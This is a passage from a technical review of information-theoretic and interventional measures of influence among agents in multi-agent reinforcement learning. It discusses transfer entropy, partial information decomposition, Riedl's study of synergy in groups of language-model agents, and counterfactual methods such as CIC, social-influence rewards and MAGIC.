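In their other example, transfer entropy misses real influence. $X$ and $Y$ both act at random, and a third agent follows $Z_t = X_{t-1} \oplus Y_{t-1}$. Changing the action of $X$ or $Y$ alone would always change $Z$'s next action, yet the transfer entropy from each to $Z$ is zero. Conditional transfer entropy detects both links, but it assigns 1 bit to each, although $Z$'s action has only 1 bit of entropy in total.

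Directed action information (DAI) has the same limitation because it considers one pair of agents at a time. Suppose an agent opens a door only if the latest signals from two teammates differ, and each signal is a fresh random choice. The agent's OAR is 1 bit, but the DAI from each teammate is 0. We could detect this influence by treating the two teammates as a single source. In a team of ten, though, we would have to check 36 pairs and 84 trios of teammates for each agent.

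### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Both examples are confusing only if we think of conditioning as subtracting a variable's influence. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, introduced a way to describe what conditioning actually does. Their partial information decomposition splits the information that two sources, $R_1$ and $R_2$, carry about a target $S$ into four parts. Each source may have unique information that the other lacks ($U_1$ and $U_2$). Redundant information ($\text{Red}$) is available from either source, and synergistic information ($\text{Syn}$) only from the two together. This gives

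$$I(S;R_1,R_2) = U_1 + U_2 + \text{Red} + \text{Syn}$$

$$I(S;R_1) = U_1 + \text{Red}$$

$$I(S;R_1 \mid R_2) = U_1 + \text{Syn}$$

The last line follows from subtracting $I(S;R_2) = U_2 + \text{Red}$ from the total. Conditioning on $R_2$ therefore removes the redundant information and adds the synergistic information. For the lamp that never changed, memory and current observation were redundant, so conditioning reduced the information from 1 bit to 0. For the agent that responded to changes in the lamp, memory and current observation were synergistic, so conditioning raised it from 0 to 1 bit.

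*Generalized Measures of Information Transfer* (Williams and Beer, 2011) treats the target's own past as the second source and splits transfer entropy into a unique (state-independent) part and a synergistic (state-dependent) part. For example, a caller might direct a runner who can go left or right. To send the runner a particular way, the caller needs to know the runner's current direction if the commands are "carry on" and "turn round", but not if they are "left" and "right". When the commands are random, transfer entropy is 1 bit for both sets, but it is all unique for "left" and "right" and all synergistic for "carry on" and "turn round".

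Williams and Beer applied this split to the recordings of a sleeping patient that Schreiber had analysed. The state-independent transfer between heart rate and breathing was consistent with zero in both directions. The transfer entropy was therefore all synergistic and the lagged mutual information all redundant, so the two measures had captured entirely different information in the same data.

We need a definition of redundancy to calculate the four parts, because ordinary information theory gives only three independent equations. For each possible outcome of the target, Williams and Beer work out how much each source reveals about it and keep the smaller amount. They define redundancy as the average of these minimums.

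One of their examples can be recast as a team task. An agent has to go to landmark A, B or C, with equal probability. One scout raises a flag if the goal is A, another raises a flag if it is B, and the agent always goes to the correct landmark. The agent's choice has 1.585 bits of entropy, and each flag alone carries 0.918 bits about it. A lowered flag rules out one of the three landmarks, which gives 0.585 bits, and a raised flag gives more. At least one flag is always down, so the minimum across the two flags is 0.585 bits for every outcome, and this is the redundancy. Each flag then has 0.333 bits of unique information, and the remaining 0.333 bits are synergistic.

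### No agreed measure of redundancy

Williams and Beer's definition compares only how much the sources reveal, not whether they reveal the same thing. Lizier and colleagues describe the standard counterexample, in which two sources are independent random bits and the target is a copy of both. Each source reveals 1 bit about every outcome, so the definition gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy. One would expect 1 bit of unique information from each source, with no redundancy or synergy.

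This led researchers to propose an identity axiom, which requires redundancy to equal the mutual information between the two sources when the target is a copy of both. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) offered a replacement measure for two sources that keeps every part non-negative. But *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proved that for arbitrary numbers of sources, no decomposition can satisfy Williams and Beer's axioms and the identity axiom while keeping every part non-negative. Researchers haven't agreed on which requirement to drop, so the amount of synergy a paper reports depends on its chosen definition as well as on the agents.

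James and colleagues used a different method, borrowed from cryptography, to define the "intrinsic" flow from $X$ to $Y$. They treat $X$'s past and $Y$'s present as two parties trying to agree on a secret key, with $Y$'s past as the eavesdropper. The intrinsic flow is how much secret key the two parties could share, and in practice they calculate an upper bound on it. The method gives sensible answers in simple cases. It classifies the information as entirely intrinsic when one agent copies a random one, entirely shared when two agents alternate in step, and entirely synergistic under the exclusive-or rule. However, this is one of several possible definitions, and a researcher still has to choose among them.

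### Teammates with the same information

Redundancy can hide influence just as synergy can. Suppose an enemy is equally likely to come from the left or the right. Two scouts both see which side it is coming from and signal this to a defender, who goes to that side. Each signal carries 1 bit about the defender's choice, but once we know one signal, the other adds nothing. The transfer entropy from each scout, conditional on the other's signal, is therefore zero.

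*Information Flows in Causal Networks* (Ay and Polani, 2006) analyses two systems that fit this description. In one, the defender follows the first scout and ignores the second. In the other, the defender follows the scouts if they agree and picks a side at random if they don't. The scouts always agree, so the two systems produce identical recordings.

To tell the systems apart, we have to set the signals ourselves. If we vary the first scout's signal and hold the second scout's fixed, the first scout's signal conveys 1 bit to the defender in the first system and 0.311 bits in the second. By symmetry, the second scout's signal also conveys 0.311 bits in the second system. Both scouts therefore influence the defender in the second system, although each has a conditional transfer entropy of zero. A researcher who discarded every source with a score of zero would discard both and be unable to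 explain the defender's behaviour.

### Prediction and causal effect

Ay and Polani's measure has the same form as conditional mutual information, but uses the probabilities that would hold if someone set the variables. With a hat to mark a value that we set, the information flow from $A$ to $B$ while holding $S$ fixed is

$$I(A \to B \mid \hat{S}) = \sum_{s} p(s) \sum_{a} p(a \mid \hat{s}) \sum_{b} p(b \mid \hat{a}, \hat{s}) \log_2 \frac{p(b \mid \hat{a}, \hat{s})}{\sum_{a'} p(a' \mid \hat{s})\, p(b \mid \hat{a}', \hat{s})}$$

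Seeing one variable's value can help us predict another variable even when setting that value would not change the other. Suppose two guards see the same hidden event and both report it correctly. Their reports share 1 bit of information, because we can infer the event from one report and therefore predict the other. But if we changed one guard's report, the other would stay the same, so the information flow between them is zero.

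Ay and Polani add a variable that is the exclusive-or of the two reports, like an alarm that sounds only if the reports differ. They never differ, so the alarm never sounds, has zero entropy, and shares no information with any other variable. But if we held one report fixed and changed the event, the other report would change and the alarm would sound. The information flow from the event to the alarm, with one report held fixed, is 1 bit.

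Predictive information fails to show influence when the signal never changes. If a lamp is on in every episode and makes an agent press a button, the mutual information between lamp and button is zero. Ay and Polani's information flow is also zero, because it weights each setting of the lamp by how often that setting occurs. They describe it as a measure of the "visible" contribution of a cause. Their separate definition of causal independence considers every possible setting, so under that definition the button does depend on the lamp. We would also get 1 bit if we switched the lamp on and off equally often. A causal measure therefore depends on which changes we consider.

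Predictive information can also fail to show a causal effect when signals vary predictably. Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, compared measures of the two in a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1 and update according to their own value and their two neighbours' values. Under the rule they studied, patterns called gliders move across a repeating background. Background cells depend on their neighbours to keep the cycle going, because its longest sequences take four steps to repeat, which is longer than a two-valued cell could sustain alone. But a background cell's last 16 values predict its next one almost perfectly, so transfer entropy there is close to zero. Transfer entropy is high in the gliders, while information flow, the measure of causal effect, is about the same in the gliders and the background.

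If two agents keep up a long routine by responding to each other, each agent's own past may predict everything it does, so transfer entropy may not distinguish the team from the background. In Ay and Polani's smallest example, two agents start with different actions and both alternate between 0 and 1. Transfer entropy is zero whether or not they respond to each other, as with the earlier alternating agents. But with the target's last action held fixed, the information flow is 1 bit if the agents copy each other and 0 if each alternates on its own.

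The amount of history we include affects which question we answer. These are Lizier and Prokopenko's averages for the influence of each cell on its right-hand neighbour:

| Measure | Past values of the target | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer entropy | 16 | 0.080 |
| Transfer entropy given the other neighbour | 16 | 0.193 |
| Transfer entropy given the other neighbour | 1 | 0.521 |
| Information flow | 1 | 0.523 |

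Transfer entropy computed with a long target history measures the information the source adds about the target's next value beyond what the target's past provides. If the history is short, it can approximate the direct causal effect, but only if we condition on all the other direct causes, including every past value of the target that directly affects its next value. Choosing the right variables for a trained team usually requires knowing how the agents work.

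Even with the right variables, recordings may lack the combinations of events needed to show influence. Lizier and Prokopenko give the example of a short circuit that causes a fire only if there is flammable material nearby. If the recordings never include a short circuit near flammable material without another trigger for the fire, transfer entropy can't reveal the link.

Private information flow (PIF) can be zero even when a teammate strongly influences an agent, because PIF holds the agent's history and observation fixed. This blocks every route by which the teammate could affect the agent.

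### Transfer entropy as a measure of prediction

Defenders of these measures usually argue that they are meant to measure something else. In *Granger causality is designed to measure effect, not mechanism*, Barrett and Barnett (2013) replied to critics who complained that Granger causality doesn't track the strength of the links in the model that generated the data. They answered that it is meant to measure how much the prediction error falls when we take the interaction into account, not the strength of those links. Confusingly, they call this reduction a "causal effect", a term that Lizier and Prokopenko reserve for the result of changing something.

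James, Barnett and Crutchfield accept transfer entropy as a measure of reduced uncertainty and object only to calling it a flow. *When Two Become One*, a study of brain dynamics, says that researchers can use it, under strong assumptions, to test whether a causal interaction exists, but not to measure how strong the interaction is. *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?* (2019) argues that causal errors are unavoidable because Shannon's information is itself undirected. I think this misidentifies the cause, because Ay and Polani also use Shannon's formula, and their measure separates the cases above by applying it to different probabilities.

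The defence holds if the goal is only prediction, but it doesn't justify treating a DAI above its baseline as evidence of causal influence. Tessera and colleagues do this in one of their decision rules, despite their own caveat.

### Synergy in groups of language models

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, used partial information decomposition to ask whether a group of language models is more than a collection of individuals. Unlike the teams in the audit, the agents had not trained together. Each proposed a whole number, and the group succeeded if the numbers added up to a hidden target. The agents didn't know the group's size or the others' guesses, and after each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all the agents react the same way, the total swings back and forth, so they do better if they take on different roles.

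The main experiment ran 200 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents under each of three prompts. The plain prompt gave only the rules. The persona prompt also gave each agent a name, an occupation and personality traits. The third prompt added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

Riedl reduced each agent's guess to high or low relative to an equal share of the target, and calculated three main measures:

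- **Emergence capacity** is the synergy between two agents' current guesses about their joint next guesses.
- **The practical criterion** is how well the group's current error predicts its next error, minus the sum of what each agent's guess predicts about it. Redundancy between agents can make it negative.
- **The coalition test** is how well three agents' guesses together predict the group's next error, and how much this improves on the best pair.

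As controls, Riedl shuffled the recordings in two ways. One shuffle mixed up the agents' identities. The other shifted agents' sequences in time, which kept each agent's own pattern but broke its alignment with the other agents' sequences.

Emergence capacity and the practical criterion were both significantly above their baselines with all three prompts. But the evidence from individual groups is weak, because only about 3.5% of them had a practical criterion with a $p$-value below 0.05, and chance alone would produce about 5%. The combined test was highly significant, which can happen if many groups have moderately low $p$-values. This suggests a slight tendency across many groups, but doesn't show that any particular group had become an integrated team.

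The counterexample with two copied bits is also a problem for emergence capacity. Suppose two agents never interact, and each keeps repeating its own high or low guess. Their next pair of guesses copies their current pair, so Williams and Beer's definition, which Riedl used, gives 1 bit of synergy. The definition Riedl tried as a check, which takes the smaller of the two sources' mutual information with the target, also gives 1 bit. The time-shift control guards against this error because the shifted sequences contain the same false synergy. The baseline for the main figures is less reassuring because it shuffles blocks of two rounds, which separates about half of all consecutive rounds. However, Riedl reports that the result held after removing the predictions of a model with no synergy between agents.

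The prompts differed most clearly in the coalition test, where three agents' guesses predicted the group's next error only when the agents were told to think about others ($p = 3.5 \times 10^{-14}$). Even then, three agents predicted no better than the best pair, so Riedl attributes the stability to agents aligning with one another rather than to more complex synergy. Agents also differed from one another more consistently when they had personas, and more consistently still when the instruction was added.

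Riedl assigned the prompts at random, so we can conclude that they changed how the groups behaved. But the synergy may overstate how much the agents influenced one another, because they saw only the same group feedback. A shared signal like this can make their guesses depend on one another even if no agent is adapting to any other in particular.

The link to performance is weaker. Success rates didn't differ significantly between the three prompts. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but groups with more of both tended to do better ($p = 0.014$). The third prompt's estimated benefit to performance through higher synergy fell just short of significance ($p = 0.053$). Three other models, Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3, also showed strong signs of synergy, while the smaller Llama 3.1 8B mostly failed to stop the total from swinging. Riedl acknowledges that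 these results all come from a single task.

*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) presents these experiments as a model for testing claims that a group of AI agents is greater than the sum of its parts. It states that performance improves only when agents have both alignment and complementary roles. That is a reasonable summary of the pattern across groups, but Riedl didn't vary synergy and redundancy directly, so something else may have made some groups both better coordinated and more successful.

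## What do interventions add?

A recording shows only what an agent did in the situations that arose. With a trained agent, we can also create situations by giving the policy a different message, swapping its hidden state for another, or forcing a teammate to take a different action, and then measure how the policy's action probabilities change. If we save the simulator's state and random draws, we can rerun the rest of the episode with everything else the same.

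### Signalling without listening

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two things that people often call communication in agents that learn to communicate. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages are statistically related to its own observations or actions. It shows positive listening if changing the message it receives would change its behaviour. Most metrics in use at the time measured signalling. One of them, speaker consistency, is the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action.

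These metrics were tested in small games between two agents whose interests overlap only partly. Each agent has a payoff table that gives its reward for every combination of their actions, and both agents can see both tables. One agent sends a message, the other replies, and then both act at the same time.

The agents didn't learn to communicate when the payoffs were the same in every round, but when the payoffs were redrawn each round, the messages became informative about the sender's next action. Speaker consistency in the smallest game was about 0.20 nats, out of a possible 0.69 for a choice between two actions.

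Lowe and colleagues then trained new agents and replaced every message with a random one before either agent saw it. These messages couldn't have affected anyone, but speaker consistency was about the same:

| Training | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Messages scrambled | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message output not trained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
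| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

This happens because, in the normal setup, one network produces both the message and the action, and its shared layers learn to separate situations that call for different actions. Even an untrained message output attached to those layers tends to produce different messages before different actions, and most of the relationship disappears when the networks are separate (last two rows).

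Scrambling the messages hardly affected the agents' rewards either. The messages seem to have been redundant, because a network trained to predict the other agent's action did about as well from the payoffs alone as from the payoffs and the message.

### The causal influence of communication

To measure listening directly, Lowe and colleagues proposed the causal influence of communication (CIC). The one-step version works as follows:

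1. Generate a game and give both agents their observations.
2. Read the probability $p(m)$ of every possible message from the speaker's policy.
3. Give each message to the listener in turn, keep its other inputs the same, and read off its action probabilities $p(a \mid m)$.
4. Calculate the mutual information between message and action in that game, then average over $G$ games.

$$\text{CIC} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} \sum_{m} p_g(m) \sum_{a} p_g(a \mid m) \log \frac{p_g(a \mid m)}{p_g(a)}$$

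Here $p_g(a)$ is the listener's average probability of action $a$ in game $g$, with each message weighted by $p_g(m)$.

It is important to calculate the information within each game, because pooling games can hide it. Suppose a speaker announces 0 or 1 at random, and the payoffs reward the listener for matching the announcement in half of the games and for doing the opposite in the other half. If the listener always takes the rewarded action, message and action share 1 bit of information within each game but none when all the games are pooled.

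Changing the message usually had almost no effect on the trained agents. CIC was within 2% of its minimum in 89.3% of games with two actions and 99.9% of games with eight. The paper gives this minimum as 1.386 nats for two actions, which is the logarithm of the number of messages, but the formula gives zero when messages have no effect. The published values seem to include a constant that isn't in the formula. If so, the average effect with two actions was only about 0.02 nats. The scrambling experiment doesn't depend on this calculation, so it still shows that signalling can arise without listening.

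CIC can also be zero when the receiver is listening. In version A of the sender and receiver, the sender always sends the true bit. In any one game, its policy therefore gives that message a probability of 1 and the other message no weight, so CIC is zero, even though the receiver follows the message 90% of the time. Weighting both messages equally gives 0.531 bits. When a speaker is nearly deterministic, it is worth calculating CIC with equal weights as well.

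### Counterfactual influence as a training reward

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developed a closely related measure, but used it to train agents. An agent earns extra reward when its action changes what another agent does. In the basic version, agent $j$ sees agent $k$'s action before choosing its own, and the calculation has four steps:

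1. Record $k$'s action, $j$'s observation $s_t^j$ and $j$'s hidden state $u_t^j$.
2. Replace $k$'s action with each alternative, and calculate $j$'s action probabilities with $s_t^j$ and $u_t^j$ held fixed.
3. Average these probabilities, weighting each alternative by how likely $k$ was to choose it.
4. Calculate the divergence between $j$'s probabilities given $k$'s real action and this average.

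The reward for $k$ is the sum over all the agents it can influence:

$$c_t^k = \sum_{j \neq k} D\Big[\, p(a_t^j \mid a_t^k, s_t^j, u_t^j) \,\Big\|\, \sum_{\tilde{a}} p(\tilde{a} \mid s_t^j, u_t^j)\; p(a_t^j \mid \tilde{a}, s_t^j, u_t^j) \Big]$$

where $\tilde{a}$ stands for any action $k$ could have taken. Jaques and colleagues prove that for each $j$, the average of this divergence over $k$'s actions is the mutual information between the two agents' actions, given $j$'s observation and hidden state.

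The value for a single action can be very different from the average. Suppose $k$ goes left or right, and $j$ copies it with 10% errors:

| Probability that $k$ goes right | Influence of going right | Influence of going left | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.531 bits | 0.531 bits | 0.531 bits |
| 0.9 | 0.036 bits | 1.786 bits | 0.211 bits |

Agent $j$ responds the same way in both rows, but $k$'s rare action gets a much higher score. If $k$ always went right, its influence would be zero, for the same reason that CIC is zero with a deterministic sender.

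This measure resembles action–action coupling (AA), but AA concerns agents that choose without seeing each other's current actions. Jaques and colleagues instead assume that influencers act first and that no influenced agent is also an influencer. They also need access to $j$'s policy, and they hold $j$'s hidden state fixed because earlier events might otherwise link the two actions. In later experiments, they relaxed these assumptions by measuring the effect of messages that arrive one step later, or by having each agent learn a model that predicts the others' actions. With a learned model, inaccurate predictions make the influence score inaccurate.

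The extra reward increased the group's total reward in two games where agents collect apples. In one run, an influencer learned to move only when it was going for an apple, so its movement revealed apples that a teammate couldn't see.

In the experiments with messages, an agent's influence exceeded its own average in fewer than 10% of steps. The mutual information between its messages and the listener's next actions was high in those steps, but not over the whole recording. An average over an episode can therefore hide a few moments when one agent strongly affects another.

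We should be careful about using such a score to evaluate agents that were trained to raise it. Training rewards them for influencing one another whether or not this helps the team, and Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence can be uncooperative.

### Effects on teammates' certainty

*Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues, 2025) introduces Intended Cooperation Value (ICV), a method for explaining trained agents when no reward or value estimate is available.

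All the agents first choose their actions in the same state. The method then holds these actions fixed and applies them one at a time, in random order. After each action, it gives the updated state to the agents whose actions have not yet been applied and checks how their action probabilities have changed. An agent gets credit for making its teammates more certain what to do. For example, if its action changes a teammate's probabilities from an even choice among four actions to 0.85 for one and 0.05 for each of the others, the teammate's entropy falls by 1.15 bits. A second score measures whether agents would act alike in each other's positions.

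Selmonaj and colleagues compared these scores with changes in the agents' value functions, which estimate future reward. In a foraging game where agents must gather around an apple to pick it up, actions that made teammates more certain what to do also tended to raise their expected reward. But in a game of tag, approaching predators made the prey more certain while lowering its expected reward. Changes in certainty and expected reward didn't strictly match in simulated football either, so an increase in certainty is not a reliable sign that an agent benefits.

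The method assumes that agents can see the full state and that each action changes only the acting agent's part of it. If a simulator applies all actions at once, the researchers build the intermediate states afterwards by combining some agents' new positions with others' old ones. The policies may never have encountered such states in training.

### Effects several steps later

An action may affect a teammate only after several steps, as when one agent moves aside so that another can reach a better position. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, reward agents for delayed effects like this one. For each action an agent takes, they substitute 64 alternatives while holding the state and the other agents' current actions fixed. A learned model of the environment then predicts the next few steps, during which all the agents follow their usual policies. The score is the average distance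 between the teammates' predicted futures with the real action and with the alternatives:

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{1}{K(N-1)} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{j \ne i} \sum_{h} w_h \operatorname{dist}\big(z_{j,h}^{\text{real}},\, z_{j,h}^{(k)}\big)$$

where $z_{j,h}$ describes teammate $j$ after $h$ steps, $K$ is the number of alternatives, $N$ is the number of agents and the weights $w_h$ add up to 1. This is a distance between states, not an amount of information. Because a large effect can be harmful, the method reduces the reward when the team's expected return fell at that step.

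On six SMAC and SMACv2 maps, teams trained this way won 86.0% of games on average, compared with 73.3% for ordinary MAPPO. The method from *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which rewards only an agent's effect on its teammates' next states, won 78.1%. On three of the maps, removing the adjustment for harmful effects lowered the average win rate from 88.8% to 84.4%, so it seems to matter whether influence helps the team.

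Yu and colleagues also tested how far ahead the model could usefully predict. In this table, accuracy is the model's ability to tell actions with large effects from actions with small ones, where 0.5 is no better than chance:

| Steps predicted | Accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 82.5% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 88.8% |
| 5 | 0.82 | 86.3% |
| 8 | 0.58 | 74.7% |
| 10 | 0.49 | 68.2% |

Looking ahead helped at first, but the predicted effects were useless after ten steps. When explaining a trained team, we can avoid this problem by rerunning the real simulator instead of using a learned model. The win rates show that the reward improves training, but the score may still explain particular decisions incorrectly.

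### Adding noise to observations

Tessera and colleagues used an intervention to test whether OAR is related to how well a team copes with noisy observations. They added Gaussian noise to each number in the observations of feed-forward IPPO teams from two MPE tasks. The noise had a standard deviation of up to half that number's usual standard deviation.

The return fell more in Simple Spread, where OAR was higher, than in Simple Reference, as expected if agents with a high OAR rely more on their observations. However, two tasks give only one comparison, which would come out this way half the time by chance if OAR were unrelated to the size of the drop. Other differences between the tasks could also explain the result.

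A high OAR also doesn't necessarily make an agent sensitive to noise. Suppose a lamp appears in the observation as 0 or 1, equally often, and the agent presses a button whenever the number is above 0.5. OAR is 1 bit, the highest possible. The lamp's standard deviation is 0.5, so the strongest noise has a standard deviation of 0.25. This noise changes the agent's action only if it exceeds two standard deviations in the wrong direction, which happens about 2% of the time. An agent that has to steer precisely could suffer much more from the same noise. Tessera and colleagues also warn that high mutual information doesn't guarantee sensitivity to noise.

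A better test would compare many teams trained on the same task, to see whether those with a higher OAR lose more return.

### What can go wrong with an intervention

An intervention can disrupt an agent simply because the new input is unfamiliar. Lowe and colleagues therefore warn against testing communication by setting all messages to zero after training, because the network may fail even if the messages were useless. They recommend training a second team without the channel. Comparing the two teams shows whether communication improves the return, but the second team may learn a different way to coordinate, so the comparison can't show how the first team used its messages.

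We can test the first team by replacing a message or hidden state with one from another episode. Each input is then realistic, though the combination may not be. For example, an agent that has almost reached the left landmark might receive a memory of heading right. Choosing a replacement from the same time step and a similar position reduces this problem.

Effects can also cancel. If a message makes an agent more likely to go left in half of the episodes and less likely in the other half, the average change may be zero. Selmonaj and colleagues mention that contributions can cancel in their averages. We can avoid this by averaging the size of each change, or by looking at the whole distribution. If two teammates, like the two scouts, send the same information, we may have to change both messages to see an effect.

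The size of an effect also depends on the baseline. CIC and the influence reward compare an action or message with the alternatives the policy was likely to choose, MAGIC compares it with randomly sampled alternatives, and ICV compares the state before and after an action. These methods can therefore give different results for the same behaviour.

Finally, following every possible change takes a lot of computation. With five agents, ten actions and 100 steps, there are 4,500 ways to change a single action in one episode, and following each to the end would take about 225,000 simulator steps. In *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) reduce the computation needed for testing by running only episodes whose starting state makes the agents' estimates of future reward disagree. In most of their experiments, this found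 more failures than random or genetic search. They also point out that tests which disturb observations or actions don't look for situations where undisturbed agents fail to coordinate.

### A protocol for one recurrent team

Consider again the listener that hears once, at step 2 of 20, which of four equally likely landmarks to visit. Suppose it has a recurrent policy, receives no other observations, stands still at step 1, and then always moves in the right direction. We could test it as follows:

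1. Freeze both agents' networks and record 1,000 episodes, saving the simulator's state, the hidden states and the random draws at every step.
2. Rerun some episodes without changing anything. They should come out exactly the same.
3. Calculate OAR, HAR, PIF and AA separately for each step, and DAI over the whole episode.
4. Carry out the interventions in the table below, taking each new message or hidden state from the same step of an episode with a different landmark.
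5. Repeat the swaps using episodes with the same landmark. If the listener now changes direction, the swap itself is disturbing the network.

| Result and possible reading | Intervention | If the reading is right | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAR is 2 bits at step 2: the listener acts on the message | Swap the message it receives | It heads for the other landmark | It goes to the original landmark |
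| HAR is 2 bits from step 3: it remembers the landmark | Swap its hidden state at step 10 | It turns towards the other landmark | It keeps going the same way |
| PIF is above its null: it uses information that only the speaker has | Swap the speaker's observation and hidden state at step 10, keeping the listener's recorded inputs the same | Its action probabilities change, so the record is missing an input | Nothing changes, so the score comes from estimation error or a common cause |
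| AA is above its null: the agents affect each other within a step | Make the speaker send a different message at step 10 | The listener's action at step 10 changes | Nothing changes until step 11 at the earliest |
| DAI is 0.1 bits: the speaker has little influence | Change the message sent at step 1 and rerun the episode | Few of the listener's moves change | All 19 moves from step 2 change |

For this team, the first two readings are right and the last is wrong. DAI is low only because it counts the message once, when it arrives. If PIF or AA is above its null, the interventions should show that the reading in the table is wrong, because execution is decentralised and the listener's record is complete.

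Swapping the hidden state is more informative than resetting it to zero. After a reset, the listener might stand still, as it does at step 1. That would show that it needs its memory, but not that the memory contains the landmark.

Interventions take relatively few simulator steps for a team this small. Trying all three alternative messages in each of the 1,000 episodes takes 60,000 steps, or 0.6% of the ten million that Tessera and colleagues used to train each MPE team.

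Another test is to pair the listener with speakers from other training runs, much as scripted partners replaced learners in the Prediction Game. If each pair has invented its own code for the four landmarks, the listener will go to the right one only about a quarter of the time. It would still act on the message and remember it, but it would share its code only with its original partner.
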